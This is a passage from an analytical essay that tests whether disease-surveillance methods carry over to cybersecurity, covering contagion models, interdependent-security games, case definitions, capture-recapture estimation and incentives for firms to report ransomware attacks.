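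Cliff Zou, Weibo Gong and Don Towsley showed in 2002 that the first outbreak slowed more in its later hours than the simple equation predicts. They attributed this to people patching and disconnecting machines during the day, and to congestion from the worm's own traffic.

The immunity threshold is also harder to reach for computers. An infected server stays infectious until someone cleans it, whereas a measles patient recovers without help. If owners had taken 24 hours on average to clean a server, Code Red's reproduction number would have been 1.8 × 24, or about 43, and the immunity threshold about 98%. Slammer, a 2003 worm, spread within minutes and left owners no time to clean anything. Patching half the machines would still slow a worm like this, but it would not protect the rest the way high vaccination rates protect a newborn baby.

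In the network model of *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, owners lose their reason to pay for protection once most others have it, which leaves the network under-protected. In some cases, fewer people adopt a security technology when it improves.

For most attacks, nobody can estimate R. Dykstra and Yurcik concede that defenders often see that a system has been infected but cannot trace how. The possible routes they list include unpatched flaws, suppliers, insiders and deception of staff, some of which do not involve contagion.

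### Attacks that do not pass from victim to victim

The intruders who encrypted the furniture maker's files did their damage inside one company, and the attack could not spread from there to the second furniture maker. The number of future victims depends on how many criminals there are and what they can earn. In the model by Pym and colleagues, attackers keep joining in until the expected reward from one more attack only just covers its cost. A firm that pays a ransom can still affect others, though not through the network, because the payment adds to criminals' income and makes the next attack more attractive.

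Espionage is more selective still. Investigators first saw the GhostNet malware on computers belonging to the Dalai Lama. They then found it on dozens of others, including some in the embassies of India, Malaysia and Indonesia and at least one at a NATO headquarters. According to Rosenzweig, it let a distant operator record keystrokes and switch on a computer's camera or microphone. The main thing the victims had in common was that someone wanted to spy on them. An embassy would have done little for the other victims just by securing its own machines, but it could have helped them a great deal by finding the malware and describing it.

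This distinction matters for the first premise, because firms can depend on one another's knowledge even when they don't depend on one another's defences. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models one version of this. A defender has to protect N systems with a fixed capacity to process warnings, and a clue found on one system is useful on the others to a degree g, between 0 and 1. The attacker's advantage is then proportional to N/(1 + g(N − 1)). With ten systems and no carry-over, the advantage is ten times what it would be with one system. If clues carry over at half strength, it is 1.8 times, and if they carry over fully, the number of systems makes no difference.

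Bono derives this for a single organisation and argues that it extends to many. Some attack campaigns are visible only when several firms' records are compared, and a firm that contributes its records gets only a small part of the benefit. The extension is plausible, but a bank and a furniture maker may have few attackers in common, and the formula can't establish how useful one firm's clues are to another.

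Supplier attacks link victims in another way. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to network management software from the American company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Each customer let the code in because it came from a trusted supplier, not because another customer had infected it. Bono points out that the usual models of network contagion do not fit such attacks, because the models assume that a firm's defences work as well against an infected neighbour as against a direct attack.

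Contaminated food is a closer comparison than influenza. If a hundred people fall ill after eating salad from one batch, protecting fifty would have done nothing for the other fifty. The threshold 1 − 1/R does not apply, because the patients are not infecting anyone, and the remedy is to find the batch and recall it. Dykstra and Yurcik discuss both SolarWinds and John Snow's cholera map, which belong together because the Broad Street pump was also a common source. Local officials removed the pump's handle, although cases were already falling.

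Surveillance is especially useful against a common source. Someone with reports of odd server behaviour from twenty customers can see that they all use the same software, which a single customer can't see from one server. The security company FireEye found the SolarWinds tampering in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. When it announced the discovery, thousands of other customers learned where to look. Bono notes that shared warnings of this kind can't prevent the compromise of the supplier and only help customers detect what the intruders do afterwards.

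Some attacks combine the two patterns. NotPetya began in 2017 as a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread from machine to machine as a worm.

### When protection helps the neighbours, and when it harms them

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) worked out how contagion affects a firm's willingness to protect itself. Their main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage, but they apply the same reasoning to computers. Suppose that firms A and B have linked networks and that infection costs a firm $1 million, however many times it is infected. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of infection from outside. Protection costs $185,000 and removes that risk, but it leaves a 10% chance of infection from the other firm if that firm is unprotected.

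If neither firm protects itself, each expects to lose $200,000 to outside infection. Each also has an 80% chance of avoiding outside infection but could still be infected by its neighbour, which adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $80,000. If only A pays for protection, A's expected cost is $185,000 plus $100,000 for the risk of infection from B. B's expected cost falls from $280,000 to $200,000, because A can no longer infect it.

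The danger is different if the two firms' networhave no link and the attackers are a criminal group with enough staff for only a limited number of intrusions. When the firms are equally easy to enter, each has a 20% chance of being attacked. If only A protects itself and the group can see this, the group turns to B, whose risk doubles to 40%. If both protect themselves, the group works a little harder and attacks each as often as it did when neither was protected.

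| Expected cost per firm, including protection | Infection passes between firms | Attackers move to the easier firm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither protects itself | $280,000 each | $200,000 each |
| Only A protects itself | A: $285,000; B: $200,000 | A: $185,000; B: $400,000 |
| Both protect themselves | $185,000 each | $385,000 each |

If infection can spread between the firms, A should buy protection when B does, because A's cost is then $185,000 rather than $200,000. If B does not, A should not either, because protection would raise A's cost from $280,000 to $285,000. The firms can therefore both end up unprotected at a cost of $280,000 each, when protecting both would have cost each $185,000. Protection is worth less to a firm with more unprotected neighbours. A firm with one unprotected neighbour would pay up to $180,000 for protection. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula for computer networks,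 a firm with nine would pay only about $77,000, because much of the danger would remain even with protection.

Kunreuther and Heal point out that a firm has more reason to protect itself when its neighbours are all protected, whereas a person has less reason to get vaccinated when their neighbours all are. A few firms that go first may therefore be enough to get the rest to follow.

In the second version, each firm does better by protecting itself, whatever the other does. Both buy protection and pay $385,000 each, when they would have paid $200,000 each if neither had bought any. A's protection saved B between $80,000 and $100,000 in the first version, but here it costs B $200,000. The externality has changed from positive to negative, and the firms buy too much protection, whereas the doctrine predicts they will buy too little.

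Those numbers assume the extreme case in which protection only diverts attackers. Research on car theft suggests that some kinds of protection may instead reduce theft overall. LoJack is a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1997) reasoned that visible locks may send thieves to other cars, whereas a hidden device may deter theft generally because thieves can't tell which cars have it. Kunreuther and Heal report that Ayres and Levitt found LoJack buyers received less than a tenth of its total benefit to society.

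In Mexico, Ford fitted the device to certain new models in some states but not others. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the theft risk of protected cars fell by 48%, and that 18% of the reduction reappeared as thefts of unprotected cars elsewhere. Owners of unprotected cars therefore suffered more thefts, but total thefts still fell. The 18% figure may not apply to ransomware groups.

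Theoretical work on networks supports the same caution about the doctrine. In *Network Security and Contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013) found that firms in a network can spend too little on security, but this result relies on particular assumptions about costs and the shape of the network. When the attacker chooses where to strike, each firm has an added incentive to spend too much. Pym and colleagues reached the opposite result by assuming that attackers cannot tell strong targets from weak ones. Better protection at any target then lowers attackers' average takings, so some attackers give up and all targets benefit.

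How one firm's security affects others depends largely on what attackers can see. A ransomware group can often scan the internet for unpatched equipment, so a firm that patches may divert the group to another firm. But the group usually cannot see from outside whether a firm has good backups. If enough firms have them, fewer victims need to pay, and ransomware becomes less profitable.

### Which attacks support the premise

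| Attack | What links the victims | What one firm's protection does for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading worm | Each infected machine attacks more machines | Slows the spread |
| Botnet such as Conficker | Infected machines attack third parties | Removes a source of attacks |
| Supplier compromise | The same supplier | Little, unless the firm is the supplier |
| Targeted ransomware | The same criminals | Sends them elsewhere, or makes the crime less profitable |
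| Espionage | The same spies | Little, and may send them elsewhere |

The premise that one organisation's security depends on everyone else's holds fully for worms and botnets, which were the main concern of Staniford's team and Charney. It also holds for supplier attacks, but there the supplier's security matters most, so the natural response is to set standards for suppliers rather than raise the general level of protection. With targeted ransomware and espionage, organisations depend on each other mainly for information, because one victim's account of an attack can help the next potential victim even where the first victim's firewall cannot.

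Even full interdependence would not by itself justify a body like the CDC. Kunreuther and Heal consider insurance, liability, fines, subsidies, inspections, regulation and industry association rules as ways to make firms take account of their effects on others. None of these requires a national system of incident reports. A single insurer that covered both A and B could offer each a discount for buying protection if the other bought it too. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) notes that a company managing security for many clients can likewise take account of the effects they have on one another. The case for pooling reports is strongest where firms share attackers or suppliers, because those firms lack information that a subsidy for firewalls would not provide.

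## Defining and counting cases

Firms that share attackers or suppliers gain from pooling their reports only if the reports describe the same kind of event. The second premise is therefore that people can define such events and count them. Disease surveillance is less complete than its admirers tend to assume, since health departments often hear of fewer than half the cases they should be counting. But they can often estimate how many they miss because they have a written definition of each case and a census of the population in which it occurred, whereas people who compile figures on cyberattacks usually have neither.

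### How epidemiologists agree on a case

The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists reviews the national list of diseases with the CDC every year. The list had 56 entries in 1999, according to *Endemic, Notifiable Bioterrorism-Related Diseases, United States, 1992–1999*, and now has 120. The council also approves the case definitions and sets out each one in a numbered position statement. Without common definitions, a rise in one state's cases might mean only that its officials had begun to count milder illnesses.

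Definitions often have three classes, which reflect the strength of the evidence. In CDC's *Measles 2010* (2010), a suspected case is any illness with fever and a rash that does not meet the criteria for a stronger class or for another disease. The version in the CDC surveillance manual, which dates from 2012, has only the two stronger classes:

- A probable case is an illness with a widespread rash lasting at least three days, a temperature of at least 101°F (38.3°C), and a cough, runny nose or red eyes. The patient has no known link to a laboratory-confirmed case, there are no useful test results, and no other diagnosis is more likely.
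- A confirmed case is an illness with fever and a rash, plus either laboratory evidence of measles or a direct link to a patient who has such evidence. The laboratory may have grown the virus, detected its genetic material or found certain antibodies, as long as a recent vaccination does not explain the result.

Symptoms must meet a higher standard in a probable case because they are the only evidence. When a test is positive, the fever can be lower and the rash can fade sooner.

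Health departments use the classes for different purposes. A suspected case was enough for Texas officials to start tracing contacts. The CDC does not accept reports of suspected cases, as the North Carolina Division of Public Health's *Measles (Rubeola)* (2013) notes beside the national definition. States should report both probable and confirmed cases to the CDC, but its public measles total includes only confirmed ones. Doctors should not use the definitions to make a diagnosis, so a child treated for measles may never appear in the national total.

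The choice of case class can change a total substantially. Shastri (2026), in *There are already more U.S. measles cases this year than in all*, reports that 182 probable measles cases among minors in Gaines County in March 2025 went unconfirmed for lack of information. Adding them to the county's confirmed total of 414 for the whole outbreak would have raised it by 44%. Counting every suspected case would have made the total too high. According to the CDC manual, doctors in a community alert to measles report many other feverish rashes, which inflate the total unless a laboratory rules them out.

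### Turning counts into rates

Epidemiologists compare places or years using the incidence rate, which is the number of new cases in a period divided by the number of people who could have had one. The United States had 2,289 confirmed measles cases in 2025 and a population of about 347 million, so its rate was 6.6 cases per million people. In *Cybersecurity Public Health*, Shostack imagines two measles deaths in Canada and two in the United States. Because Canada has only about 40 million people, its death rate would be nearly nine times as high.

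Dividing by the number of companies can also reverse a ranking. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there were 138 attacks on large companies (more than 250 employees) and 219 on medium-sized ones in the Netherlands from 2019 to 2022. But there are many more medium-sized companies, so each one's risk was lower, at 0.6% a year compared with about 1.3% for a large company. A police force would want the counts to plan its caseload, while an insurer would want the rates to set premiums.

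### The missing unit in cybersecurity

A statistician could count the attack on the furniture maker as one incident, one victim firm, a few dozen encrypted machines or 400 employees with stolen payroll records. If the same intruders came back a month later through the same flaw, the statistician would have to decide whether that was a new incident. The SolarWinds compromise is even harder to count, because it could be one attack on a supplier, up to 18,000 attacks on the customers who installed the tampered update, or the much smaller number of intrusions in which the attackers went on to explore a customer's network.

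All of these counts are defensible, but each needs a different denominator. Shostack considers several denominators and finds problems with all of them. "Devices" once meant mostly computers with keyboards, but now covers everything from lightbulbs to jet engines. One person may have many accounts. Internet addresses are easy to count, but most homes connect several devices through one address. The harm also needs a definition. When a criminal tricks a bank customer into giving up a password, looks at the balance and moves the money, a statistician could count the deception, the unauthorised access or the theft.

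Malware names add to the confusion because each security company can choose its own. The Conficker worm was also called Downadup and Kido, so anyone who added up three companies' figures without knowing this would have counted three worms. Software vulnerabilities already have a shared system. Since 1999, a public catalogue has given them common identification numbers, so companies can tell when they are discussing the same flaw.

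The firm is probably the best unit to start with. Governments already count firms by size and industry, and a firm usually knows whether ransomware has stopped its work. Meurs and colleagues could calculate risks because Dutch statisticians had published the number of companies in each size group. Counting firms works poorly for attacks on private individuals, and it gives a hospital chain the same weight as a dental practice unless the figures are split by size.

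### Vendor statistics

Most published figures on attacks come from companies that sell security products or help victims recover. Shostack examines a typical example, a 2025 report by the security company Sophos on incidents its staff had handled. Manufacturers asked Sophos for help most often, accounting for 25% of cases in 2023 and 16% in 2024, ahead of education at 10% and construction at 8%.

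The figures do not show that manufacturing is a dangerous business or that it became safer in 2024. Shostack asks whether manufacturers made up 32% of the company's customers or 8%. At 32%, they would have needed help half as often as the average customer, and at 8%, twice as often. Manufacturing's share of cases could also have fallen from 25% to 16% without any change in manufacturing, for example if the company handled 25 manufacturing cases in each year while its total caseload grew from 100 to 156.

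The report also states that 84% of its data came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Most organisations are that small, so the figure cannot show whether small ones are at greater risk. Shostack would also want to know what fraction of the company's customers needed help, which the company did not publish. Even that fraction would cover only firms that chose to buy from one vendor, and they may be more careful or more worried than other firms.

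Doctors have long published descriptions of patients they have treated, and these can be valuable before anyone knows how common a disease is. A vendor's case files can likewise show how intruders got in and how long they stayed, but not how often firms in general are attacked or whether attacks are increasing.

### How much disease surveillance misses

*Lesson 5* of a CDC training course uses figures from a 1977 article to follow 100 people infected with shigella, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. Of these, 76 have symptoms and 28 see a doctor. Nine give a sample for the laboratory, seven test positive, and the local health department hears about six.

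Doctors and laboratories therefore reported six of the seven cases that a test had identified. That is good compliance, but surveillance still missed 94% of infections, mostly because there was no positive result to report. The same can happen in cybersecurity. If nobody at the furniture maker reads the alert about the unfamiliar program, the firm has nothing to report, and a legal duty to report would not help.

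The CDC course suggests that health departments may hear of nearly all diagnosed cases of rare and serious diseases such as plague and botulism. Reporting of common illnesses is much less complete. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) found that fewer than half of cases were reported for 49 of 53 diseases. In the decade before the measles vaccine arrived in 1963, health departments recorded an average of 549,000 cases a year, when the true number was probably 3 to 4 million. Although they recorded only roughly 14% to 18% of cases, the figures still showed a steep fall once vaccination began.

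Recent measles counts are incomplete too. Shastri reports that early research suggests the 2025 Texas outbreak may have had nearly twice the 762 known cases. For a large outbreak on the Utah-Arizona border, estimates from models and genetic analysis are three to four times the known size. South Carolina's health department thinks its total of 997 cases is too low but cannot say by how much.

For *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 18 experts in 2025 about weaknesses in the surveillance of emerging diseases. GAO did not measure the systems' completeness itself. The experts said that the amount of surveillance varied from state to state and that federal agencies lacked the authority to require more. They also described outdated technology and systems that could not exchange records. When a new disease appeared, the CDC had no existing agreement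 on the core facts that states should send, and negotiating with each state separately could delay reports. CDC officials answered that they had since defined a minimum set of data for four main sources, but agreements with the states were still at an early stage.

This part of the model is not worth copying, because a national cyber agency that depended on voluntary reports from 50 states, each with its own list and software, would have the same problems GAO's experts described.

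Incomplete counts can still show a trend if the share of cases that reach the authorities stays about the same. New reporting laws change that share. Suppose ransomware attacks fall from 1,000 to 750 in a year when a new law raises the share that victims report from 20% to 40%. Reports would rise from 200 to 300, and attacks would seem to have increased by half.

### What the FBI learned from Hive

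The police have occasionally been able to compare victims' reports with a criminal group's own records. In late July 2022, the FBI got into the computer networks of Hive, a ransomware group with more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, according to the Justice Department (2023). For seven months, the FBI watched the group and passed decryption keys to victims. It could also see whom Hive was attacking and check how many of them had reported the attacks.

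About 20% of the ransomware victims had reported their attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, said in CyberScoop's *The FBI’s Cynthia Kaiser on how the bureau fights ransomware* (2023) that the bureau had always known victims under-reported attacks but normally could not measure by how much. FBI Director Christopher Wray gave the same estimate at a press conference, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023).

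This is some of the best evidence on cyber reporting because it does not rely on victims' memories or a statistical model. But it covers only one group over a few months. Neither official said whether the 20% referred only to American victims. If it included foreign companies, which had less reason to call the FBI, the reporting rate among American victims was probably higher. The FBI was also contacting victims during those months, which may have prompted some reports.

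Other evidence suggests that smaller victims report less. Deadbolt ransomware mainly hit individuals and small businesses, and research cited by Meurs and colleagues found that between 2.8% and 5.1% of its victims went to the police. Hive's 20% reporting rate is higher than the 6% of shigella infections that reached a health department, and not far from the measles figures of the 1950s, so under-reporting alone does not distinguish cybercrime from disease.

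### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Without a criminal group's records, statisticians can estimate the number of uncounted cases from the overlap between two incomplete lists. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate a fish population, a researcher marks and releases some fish, then checks what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose an insurer has a list of 200 ransomware incidents and the police have a list of 150, with 30 incidents on both. The insurer therefore knows about 30 of the 150 police cases, or 20%. If it also knows about 20% of all incidents, its 200 must be a fifth of the total, and the total is 1,000. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents and m on both,

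N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

The two lists together contain 320 different incidents (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 are on neither. The margin of error is wide because the estimate depends on only 30 matches. A standard formula that accounts only for chance error gives a range of roughly 700 to 1,250 for the true total.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is often false. If the insurer tells its customers to call the police before making a claim, more incidents will be on both lists. With 60 matches instead of 30, the estimate falls to 500, although the number of attacks has not changed. If insured victims tend not to call the police, there might be only 15 matches, and the estimate would rise to 2,000.

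The lists can also overlap too much even if the insurer and the police have no contact, because some victims are more likely than others to appear on both. In the table below, large firms are more likely than small ones both to have insurance and to go to the police.

| | All incidents | Insurer's list | Police list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 200 | 120 | 90 | 54 | 200 |
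| Small firms | 800 | 80 | 60 | 6 | 800 |
| All firms as one group | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 |

Within each size group the lists are independent, so the formula gives the right answer. Ignoring size would give half the true total. Splitting the data by size solves the problem here, but victims also differ in ways that no list records, such as how embarrassed they are.

Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the insurer's records use a parent company's name and the police use a subsidiary's, someone may miss five of the 30 matches, raising the estimate from 1,000 to 1,200. The lists also have to use the same case definition. Arakaki, Ngai and Weiss (2016), in *Completeness of Neisseria meningitidis reporting in New York City, 1989–2010*, compared 1,300 health department reports of meningococcal disease with 1,525 hospital records. With 631 patients on both lists, they estimated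 that the department had received reports of 41% of cases. They then reviewed patients' charts for the last three years and found reason to doubt a third of the hospital records. A patient who never had the disease is unlikely to be in the health department's files, so such records make reporting look less complete than it is.

Meurs and colleagues had three lists of Dutch ransomware attacks: 434 from the police, 69 from a large incident-response company, and 61 from the websites where criminals publish the data of victims who do not pay. After matching the lists by name and size, they had 477 different attacks. Having a third list lets statisticians allow for some dependence between pairs of lists, and they also separated companies by size. They estimated that 41% of attacks on large companies and 40% of those on medium-sized ones were on at least one list. Their abstract wrongly describes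 these as the shares reported to the police, but some attacks were only on the other lists. The police had 48 of an estimated 138 attacks on large companies (about 35%) and 75 of 219 on medium-sized ones (about 34%).

The results depend on which lists the model treats as related. When the researchers also allowed for a link between police reports and leak sites, the estimate of unseen attacks on large companies rose from 81 to 169. Each version of the model did better on one of two standard tests of fit. The researchers blamed the instability on the data for small companies, and when they left those data out, the estimate returned to 81. They estimated 2,373 unseen attacks on small companies, with a range from 1,273 to 7,057, but called this estimate unreliable.

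They also compared their figures with a national survey, which put the average yearly risk at 3.2% for large companies and 1.9% for medium-sized ones. These are roughly two and a half to three times their own estimates, so their description of the two as closely aligned is generous. They suggest that some companies in the survey counted failed attempts, or attacks on a supplier that disrupted their own work. If so, much of the gap comes from the lack of an agreed case definition.

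Capture-recapture also requires organisations to let someone compare their lists. The Dutch have made some progress. Dialogic's *Ransomware aanvallen op instellingen en bedrijven in Nederland* found no complete overview of attacks from 2020 to 2022, even after drawing on data from antivirus companies, incident responders, insurers, the police and leak sites. By 2025, the police, prosecutors, the national cyber security centre and a group of security companies were sharing information about ransomware incidents every month, according to NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025*.

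### Proposals for a statistics bureau

In the United States, the usual proposal is a new federal office. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to review cyber policy, recommended a Bureau of Cyber Statistics in 2020. A 2021 Senate bill would have created one, but Congress did not pass it. In 2022 Congress passed CIRCIA, which did not create a separate statistical office. *Lessons for Cybersecurity from the American Public Health System*, a 2025 paper by Shostack, Camp and four other researchers, also calls for a bureau.

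Shostack's *Cybersecurity Public Health* describes a bureau that would publish authoritative figures on populations and maintain the definitions and reporting forms. Much of the data would have to come from companies with an interest in the results. He suggests that Microsoft might want to play down malware and that antivirus companies might want to exaggerate it. He also thinks a bureau might protect outside researchers better than a university can. In 2021, Facebook cut off New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements on its platform.

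A bureau could do some of this work without new powers over victims. For example, it could publish a definition of a ransomware incident and ask vendors to state how many customers they have in each industry. A vendor could refuse, but buyers and journalists would know what to ask for. Matching insurers' records with police files would be harder, because the bureau would need names or some other way to recognise a victim that appears in both.

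### Measuring without waiting for reports

A statistical office can also count cases by surveying a random sample of firms. Statistics Netherlands surveys about 20,000 companies and 22,000 self-employed people each year and has included questions on ransomware since 2021. Because the office selects the sample, it knows the denominator needed to calculate a rate. *More victims of online crime in 2024*, which reports the office's separate survey of the public, found that only 12% of hacking victims had told the police. Police records alone could not have shown this because they leave out unreported cases.

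Measuring how often a rare event happens requires a large sample. If ransomware hits 1% of firms a year, a survey of 20,000 firms will find about 200 victims, with a margin of error of 0.14 percentage points. A survey of 1,000 will find about ten, and its margin of 0.6 points is too wide to show whether the risk has changed by a third. A larger sample will not correct the bias if victims are less willing to answer than other firms. Only about half of companies respond to a similar survey in England and Wales, and in another business survey that Meurs and colleagues cite, 31% of the victims did not know or gave no answer.

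Scanning does not require anyone's cooperation. A scanner contacts addresses across the internet and records which equipment responds and, often, which software version it runs. If the furniture maker's remote-access equipment has a known flaw, a scan may find it before an intruder does. The result is more like a vaccination rate than a case count. Measles vaccination among American kindergartners fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, which health officials can treat as a warning before any child falls ill. The share of remote-access devices without the latest patch could serve the same purpose.

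Shodan and Shadowserver, two services that scan the internet, already publish data on vulnerable machines, but Shostack notes that neither presents the data as shares of a population. Users can sometimes calculate a share themselves. For example, they can search Shodan for web pages in Seattle with "hacked by" in the title, then divide the number of results by the number of web servers Shodan finds in the city.

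Some computer infections can also be counted without victims reporting them. Researchers counted Conficker infections by taking control of domains that the worm was programmed to contact and recording which machines connected. The count was approximate because some machines shared an internet address. Wastewater testing similarly detects viruses from people who have no symptoms and have not seen a doctor. GAO puts the national programme at about 1,500 sites, covering more than 140 million people.

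A bureau would have to look inside a firm to learn whether it has working backups, or whether a spy has been reading its email for a year, because a scan from outside cannot show either. It could pay a random sample of firms to let inspectors search their logs and machines, much as a health survey might take blood samples from people who feel well. This would be expensive, and many firms would refuse, but it could find intrusions that the victims had not noticed, which questionnaires and reporting laws cannot.

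## Who reports, and what reporting costs them

The third premise is that even a bureau that paid for inspections would hear about most attacks from people who already knew of them, so it would need a way to get those people to report. Disease surveillance has an advantage in getting reports because the person who reports a case is usually not the person who is ill.

### Reporting someone else's illness

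Reporting a measles case takes a doctor a few minutes. The patient's family has to answer the questions about contacts and take any time off work or school. Nobody thinks worse of a doctor because a patient caught measles, and federal privacy law lets doctors report without the patient's permission. A laboratory has even less at stake, and its computer often sends the positive result automatically.

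When ransomware hits the furniture maker, the firm is like the patient, but it would also have to make the report itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, written in 2015 while Congress was debating legal protection, lists what such a firm might fear. An agency could release the information in response to a public records request, or a regulator could use it against the firm. The firm might also lose intellectual property rights or expose its customers' private details. The paper cites a survey of more than 700 security practitioners, half of whom gave potential liability as the main reason for staying out of sharing schemes.

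Listed companies also worry about how investors will react. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne found in 2018 that American companies' share values fell by about 0.7% in the month after they disclosed a cyberattack. The fall was about 3.6% when a company had kept quiet and outsiders uncovered the attack. This suggests that a company has less to gain from silence if the attack is likely to be discovered, but it doesn't prove that disclosure reduces the loss, because companies may hide their worst attacks.

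Some third parties could report cyberattacks the way doctors report disease. An incident response company sees how the intruders got in, an insurer sees the claim, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange may see the ransom payment. Banks and exchanges already have to report customers' suspicious payments to the US Treasury, and they are not allowed to tell the customer. The Treasury's financial crimes unit used these reports to identify about 4,200 ransomware incidents and $2.1 billion in payments for 2022 to 2024. This method misses victims who did not pay, and a bank that spots a ransom payment does not know which server the attackers entered first.

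The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) includes an option for Congress to require security firms and cloud providers to share threat information. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on incident reports, requires the victim to report. Another company may submit the report on the victim's behalf. Anyone who pays a ransom for the victim must tell the victim about its duty to report, but need not report the payment.

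There is a case for this caution. Many people opposed reporting HIV cases by name, according to *Malware and Disease*, and health officials had to consider whether people would avoid being tested. Similarly, a firm that expected its incident response company to inform the government might call its lawyer before calling the experts, or try to fix the damage itself. The risk is smaller with insurers and banks, because a firm cannot easily avoid them if it wants its claim paid or its money moved.

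### The bargain with New York's doctors

In the 1890s New York City's health department, where Hermann Biggs ran the laboratory, asked private doctors to report tuberculosis and required hospitals and other institutions to do so. In 1897 it extended the requirement to all doctors. Many objected, partly because they could lose fees if patients who feared the stigma of tuberculosis switched to more discreet doctors, and partly because they suspected the department wanted to treat their patients itself.

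Biggs promised that the department's inspectors would leave patients under private care to their own doctors, who could give the hygiene advice that an inspector would otherwise have given. The department examined sputum for the tuberculosis bacterium free of charge, which few doctors could then do themselves. A doctor who sent in a sample got a diagnosis back, and the department learned of the case.

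*Malware and Disease* treats the promise as a political compromise that put lasting limits on what officials could do with the information they collected. A department that knew a private patient's home was crowded and badly ventilated might still have had to leave the matter to the patient's doctor.

In cybersecurity, incident response companies are the nearest equivalent of Biggs's doctors. They might fear a government agency that offered their clients free help, and a promise not to compete could win them over. That promise would mean little to the furniture maker, which would probably welcome free help but wants to know whether its report could be used in court.

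### One firm's decision

A worked example shows how reporting can be worthwhile for society but not for the firm. Suppose the furniture maker has just found its files encrypted and is considering whether to send a report to a national centre. The report would cost it:

- $20,000 in staff and lawyers' time.
- $50,000 in expected legal costs, because reporting raises the chance of a $1 million lawsuit or penalty by five percentage points.
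- $20,000 in expected lost business, from a 2% chance that word gets out and a customer worth $1 million leaves.

The firm would benefit from reporting only if the centre had a key that could unlock its files. A key would save the firm $500,000, but there is only a 2% chance that the centre has one, so the expected benefit is $10,000. On average, reporting would leave the firm $80,000 worse off.

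Other firms would gain much more. If the report gives the centre a 50% chance of preventing one further attack, and an attack costs its victim $800,000, they gain $400,000 on average. Adding the reporting firm's own $10,000 benefit brings the total to $410,000 against a cost of $90,000, a net gain of $320,000. The true net gain is larger, because the $90,000 includes damages, which other people receive.

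The firm will report if

b + dF > a + l + r

where b is the expected value of what the centre sends back, F is the fine for staying silent, and d is the chance that the authorities discover the silence and impose it. On the other side are the administrative cost a, the expected legal cost l and the expected loss of business r.

| Policy | Cost to the firm of reporting | Benefit, including fines avoided | Net |
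|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | $10,000 | −$80,000 |
| Protection from legal costs | $40,000 | $10,000 | −$30,000 |
| $500,000 fine, 20% chance of discovery | $90,000 | $110,000 | +$20,000 |
| $500,000 fine, 5% chance of discovery | $90,000 | $35,000 | −$55,000 |
| 10% chance that the centre has a key | $90,000 | $50,000 | −$40,000 |
| Legal protection and a 10% chance of a key | $40,000 | $50,000 | +$10,000 |

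Legal protection removes the firm's largest cost of reporting but is not enough to persuade it to report. A fine works only if the authorities have a reasonable chance of discovering that a firm has not reported. At a 5% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $1.6 million, which could close a firm of this size. With legal protection as well, a fine of $600,000 would be enough.

The policies also produce different kinds of report. A firm that reports only to avoid a fine may have its lawyers write two careful paragraphs. A firm that hopes for a decryption key has reason to send its logs and a sample of the malware, because the centre may need both to identify the attackers. But the offer of help encourages reporting only if a firm must report to get it. During the Hive operation, the FBI also sought out victims who had not come forward and gave them keys. This was plainly right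 for those victims, but it meant that a firm could recover its files without reporting.

Fines have another weakness, which Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme modelled in 2016. An auditor who finds an unreported breach often cannot tell whether the firm concealed it or never noticed it. Punishing both is harsh on honest firms with poor detection, but punishing neither lets firms conceal breaches without penalty. Even with optimistic assumptions about the value of reports, Laube and Böhme found it hard to set a penalty that left society better off. A duty to report breaches could also lead firms to look less hard for them.

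### Hospitals that report their own infections

Public health has a similar problem, because a hospital that reports an infection caught on one of its wards may be reporting its own mistake. A common example is a bloodstream infection from a central line, a tube that staff insert into a large vein to give drugs or take blood. Good hygiene prevents many of these infections.

In 1970 the CDC began collecting figures on hospital infections from hospitals that volunteered, and it kept their identities confidential. About 300 hospitals took part in 2004. The CDC started a successor system, the National Healthcare Safety Network, in 2005. States were then beginning to pass laws that required hospitals to report, and they often published the results. From 2011 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, gave a smaller annual payment increase to hospitals that did not report certain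 central-line infections. Nearly all general hospitals now take part in the network.

Since October 2014, Medicare has gone further by cutting payments by 1% to the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for certain kinds of harm to patients, including infections that the hospitals themselves report through the network. A hospital that receives $200 million a year from Medicare would lose $2 million. Hospitals are penalised for not reporting, but the infections they report can also lose them money, so they have a reason to decide that a doubtful case doesn't meet the definition.

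Even without that penalty, hospitals failed to report many infections. Connecticut's health department checked patients' records soon after the state made reporting compulsory in 2008, and found that hospitals had reported only about half of the central-line infections that met the definition. Some of the omissions were probably honest mistakes in applying a complicated definition. The reviewers could find the missing cases because a laboratory had tested the patients' blood and kept the results. Medicare also relies on laboratory results when it asks a sample of hospitals for their positive blood cultures and checks the related patient records.

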